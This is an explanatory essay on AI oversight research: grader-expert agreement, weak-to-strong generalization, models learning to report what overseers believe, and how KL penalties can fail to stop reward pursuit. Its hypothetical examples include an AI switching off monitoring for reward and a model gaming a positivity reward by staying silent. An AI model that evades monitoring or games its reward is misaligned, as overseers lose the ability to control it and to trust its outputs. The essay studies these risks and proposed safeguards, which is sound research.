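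Several recent tests compare model graders with experts in other settings. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians made the same 82,500 decisions about medical answers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared scores for answers to business questions, and *MKA* (2026) used clear pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks. The decimals in the table are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here weight met and unmet criteria equally.

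| Test | Model with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues, model trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Hisada and colleagues, English cases | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| *GDPval*, choice between two pieces of work | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
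| *MKA*, pass or fail | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Most of the models agreed with the experts at rates within a few points of the experts' own. The type of task affected agreement much more, since nearly everyone agrees when the criteria leave little to interpret. A model can also have a similar agreement rate but apply a different standard. GPT-5.1 judged that answers met 36.9% of the criteria, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians.

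Training on physicians' verdicts raised the small, 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.777 to 0.826. This is good evidence that a model can learn expert verdicts by imitation. But the test seems to have used new answers to the same 250 medical cases, so the model had probably seen how physicians applied the same criteria to other answers.

The grader's score is also higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than they are. Suppose two physicians each independently depart from the profession's consensus on 15% of criteria. They agree with each other 74.5% of the time, but a grader that always gives the consensus verdict agrees with each of them 85% of the time, because only the physician departs from the consensus.

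In the Japanese test, Hisada and colleagues compared nine model graders with a final set of verdicts, in which a further review had settled the physicians' disagreements. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851, all higher than the physicians' agreement with each other (0.756). But the first and second physicians' verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same final set, slightly better than the best grader. The physicians had an advantage because the final set was built from their own verdicts.

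Much of the experts' judgment is in the criteria, which are given to the grader. In one of the Japanese cases, about a patient with chest pain, the machine-translated criteria still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that criterion, but 48 met a corrected version that required 119, the Japanese number. The original English test also deducted 8 points for telling someone what to do as an ambulance arrives, which is good advice. A grader that follows the criteria exactly repeats such errors. It can also miss any mistake that no criterion mentions, and *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes this problem with made-up claims in medical answers.

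### When a student outperforms its supervisor

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI looked ahead to models whose work people couldn't reliably evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human overseer. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was

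gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model with correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. The explanation is similar to one account of distillation, in which the student already has most of the ability and the labels bring it out. In reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size.

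The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must also have copied some mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every label once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues had more success with an extra term in the loss that encouraged the student to trust its own answer over the label. Although this didn't work in every setting, for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student it raised the recovered gap on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes.

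Whether a student copies a mistake depends partly on how easy the mistake is to predict. Suppose one supervisor mislabels 20% of answers at random, while another mislabels only 15% but always by approving long, wrong answers. A student can't predict the first supervisor's errors on new answers, so it will probably learn the correct rule. It can easily learn the second supervisor's habit of approving long, wrong answers, so the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple type of student, that the best choice of supervisors depends on which of their errors the student inherits.

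Other theoretical work tries to predict how much a student will improve. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier research:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how much the trained student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that disappears only under ideal conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, then the student's error is at most 0.20. If ε is also 0.12, the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. Disagreeing with the supervisor doesn't guarantee improvement by itself, because the student could be disagreeing with correct labels.

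*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes conditions in which a student outperforms its supervisor even though both have the same capacity and are trained by the same method. More labels from the supervisor can help or hurt the student, depending on the conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels.

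In theory, the gains can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found cases in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also found cases with no improvement. Their networks have only two layers, and the supervisor's errors come from its limited size. Human overseers share habits and blind spots, which a student can probably learn more easily than errors of that kind.

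### Reporting what the overseer would believe

A strong model could fit an overseer's labels by learning to report either what is true or what the overseer would conclude. Burns and colleagues discuss the second kind of model, which earlier theoretical work called the human simulator. Both kinds give the same answers wherever the overseer is right, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

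When the overseer makes mistakes, training favors a model that predicts the overseer's labels over one that reports the truth. Suppose a reviewer labels 10,000 programs as safe or unsafe, and mislabels 200 unsafe ones as safe because their flaws are too subtle to notice. One model gives 99% probability to the true label, and another gives 99% to the label the reviewer would choose. On each of the 200 wrong labels, the truthful model's loss is higher by log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, for a total of about 919 nats. Training would therefore push the model to call those programs safe even if it could detect the flaws, making it better at imitating the reviewer but worse at judging programs.

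*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence of a milder problem. In one study, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred, and the preference model favored flattering answers over truthful ones. This shows that raters reward agreement, but not that a model has a separate, more accurate judgment that its answers leave out.

The 2023 experiments may understate the problem. The strong students had not been trained specifically to predict what weak models would say, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. But language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they are already good at predicting what people will say. A future model might therefore imitate a human overseer more easily than GPT-4 imitated a much smaller model.

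The students had also probably read correct human answers to similar questions, which would have made it easier to get correct answers from them. Burns and colleagues tested this second concern by using AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen the right answers.

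Burns and colleagues suggest looking for answers that stay consistent when the wording of the question changes. That would catch a model that guesses, but a good simulation of a reviewer would be about as consistent as the reviewer. A more direct test would use questions that the researchers can answer correctly and know the overseer gets wrong. Such questions are hard to find for work that nobody can evaluate.

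### The cost of an odd action

Developers know that reward models are flawed, so they usually limit how far training can push a model toward high scores by penalizing the model's KL divergence from an imitator of human text. The penalty works like piKL's in Diplomacy, with β in place of λ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that each answer's probability is again the imitator's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the imitator gives an answer a probability of zero, no reward can make the model choose it.

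Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this protection can fail because the imitator only approximates a trusted person. Suppose an AI system faces a kind of computer failure that nobody has recorded. A trusted engineer would never switch off the monitoring, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Because of a flaw in the reward, switching off the monitoring earns 1 point and a normal repair earns 0.5.

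| β | Chance that the model switches off the monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 92% |

If the penalty used the engineer's real probabilities, the chance would be zero in every row. Some developers might set a fixed budget instead of a penalty, but always switching off the monitoring uses only 10 nats of it, or 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

The problem arises partly because KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Training an imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(model ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(model ‖ person). If a person never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the model each press it 1% of the time, the first divergence is about 0.01 nats, the second is zero, and the third is infinite.

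### Why more recordings don't solve it

Cohen and colleagues show that an ideal Bayesian imitator would not rule out odd actions, however much of the engineer's work it has seen. It considers every computer program that could describe the engineer's behavior. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the recordings.

Any program that describes the engineer has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, then pursues reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program starts with 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the shorter one's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so the recordings can't change that ratio. When the event happens, a model can start pursuing reward with a total penalty of about log(2^20), or 14 nats, however many years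 of recordings the imitator was trained on. The previous section's planner, which behaves like a researcher only in familiar situations, creates the same difficulty.

More recordings help because they leave fewer simple events that have never happened, and a more complicated event takes more bits to describe, which raises the penalty. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

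Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitator. The trained model wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so many empty replies could earn more in total than a few cheerful ones. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student did the same. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more replies.

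Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start of the conversation. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, but most of its divergence still came from silence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the model was more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of their imitator. GPT-3.5 rated conversations with Mixtral's untrained teacher above those with the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons.

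The experiment shows that a model can adopt a strange but simple pattern while diverging little from an imitator, and that a limit on the average divergence per token can miss it. But silence is a harmless failure, and the experiment doesn't show that a more capable model would take dangerous actions. It also doesn't confirm the theory's assumption that strategies for getting the most reward are simple to describe, and no real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

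### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is unsure, using an earlier design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

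The table shows how this might work for the engineer, with three plausible models.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Call a colleague | 30% | 49.99% | 40% | 30% |
| Switch off the monitoring | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that averaged the three models equally would give switching off the monitoring a probability of about 1 in 30,000, while the cautious imitator gives it zero. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the engineer's. A penalty for departing from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one for departing from the engineer.

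The designers tested the imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee chose restaurants for three fussy clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The designers also proved that the chance of asking falls toward zero over time if the correct model is among the initial ones.

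Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. A developer could train several imitators and use the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because they might all be wrong about the same thing. Someone also has to be available to answer questions, and the system might pause for human input just when it has found a good solution that no person would have thought of. Even then, the guarantee covers only how closely the system imitates the person, so if the engineer would restart the wrong server, the imitator may restart it too, without pausing.
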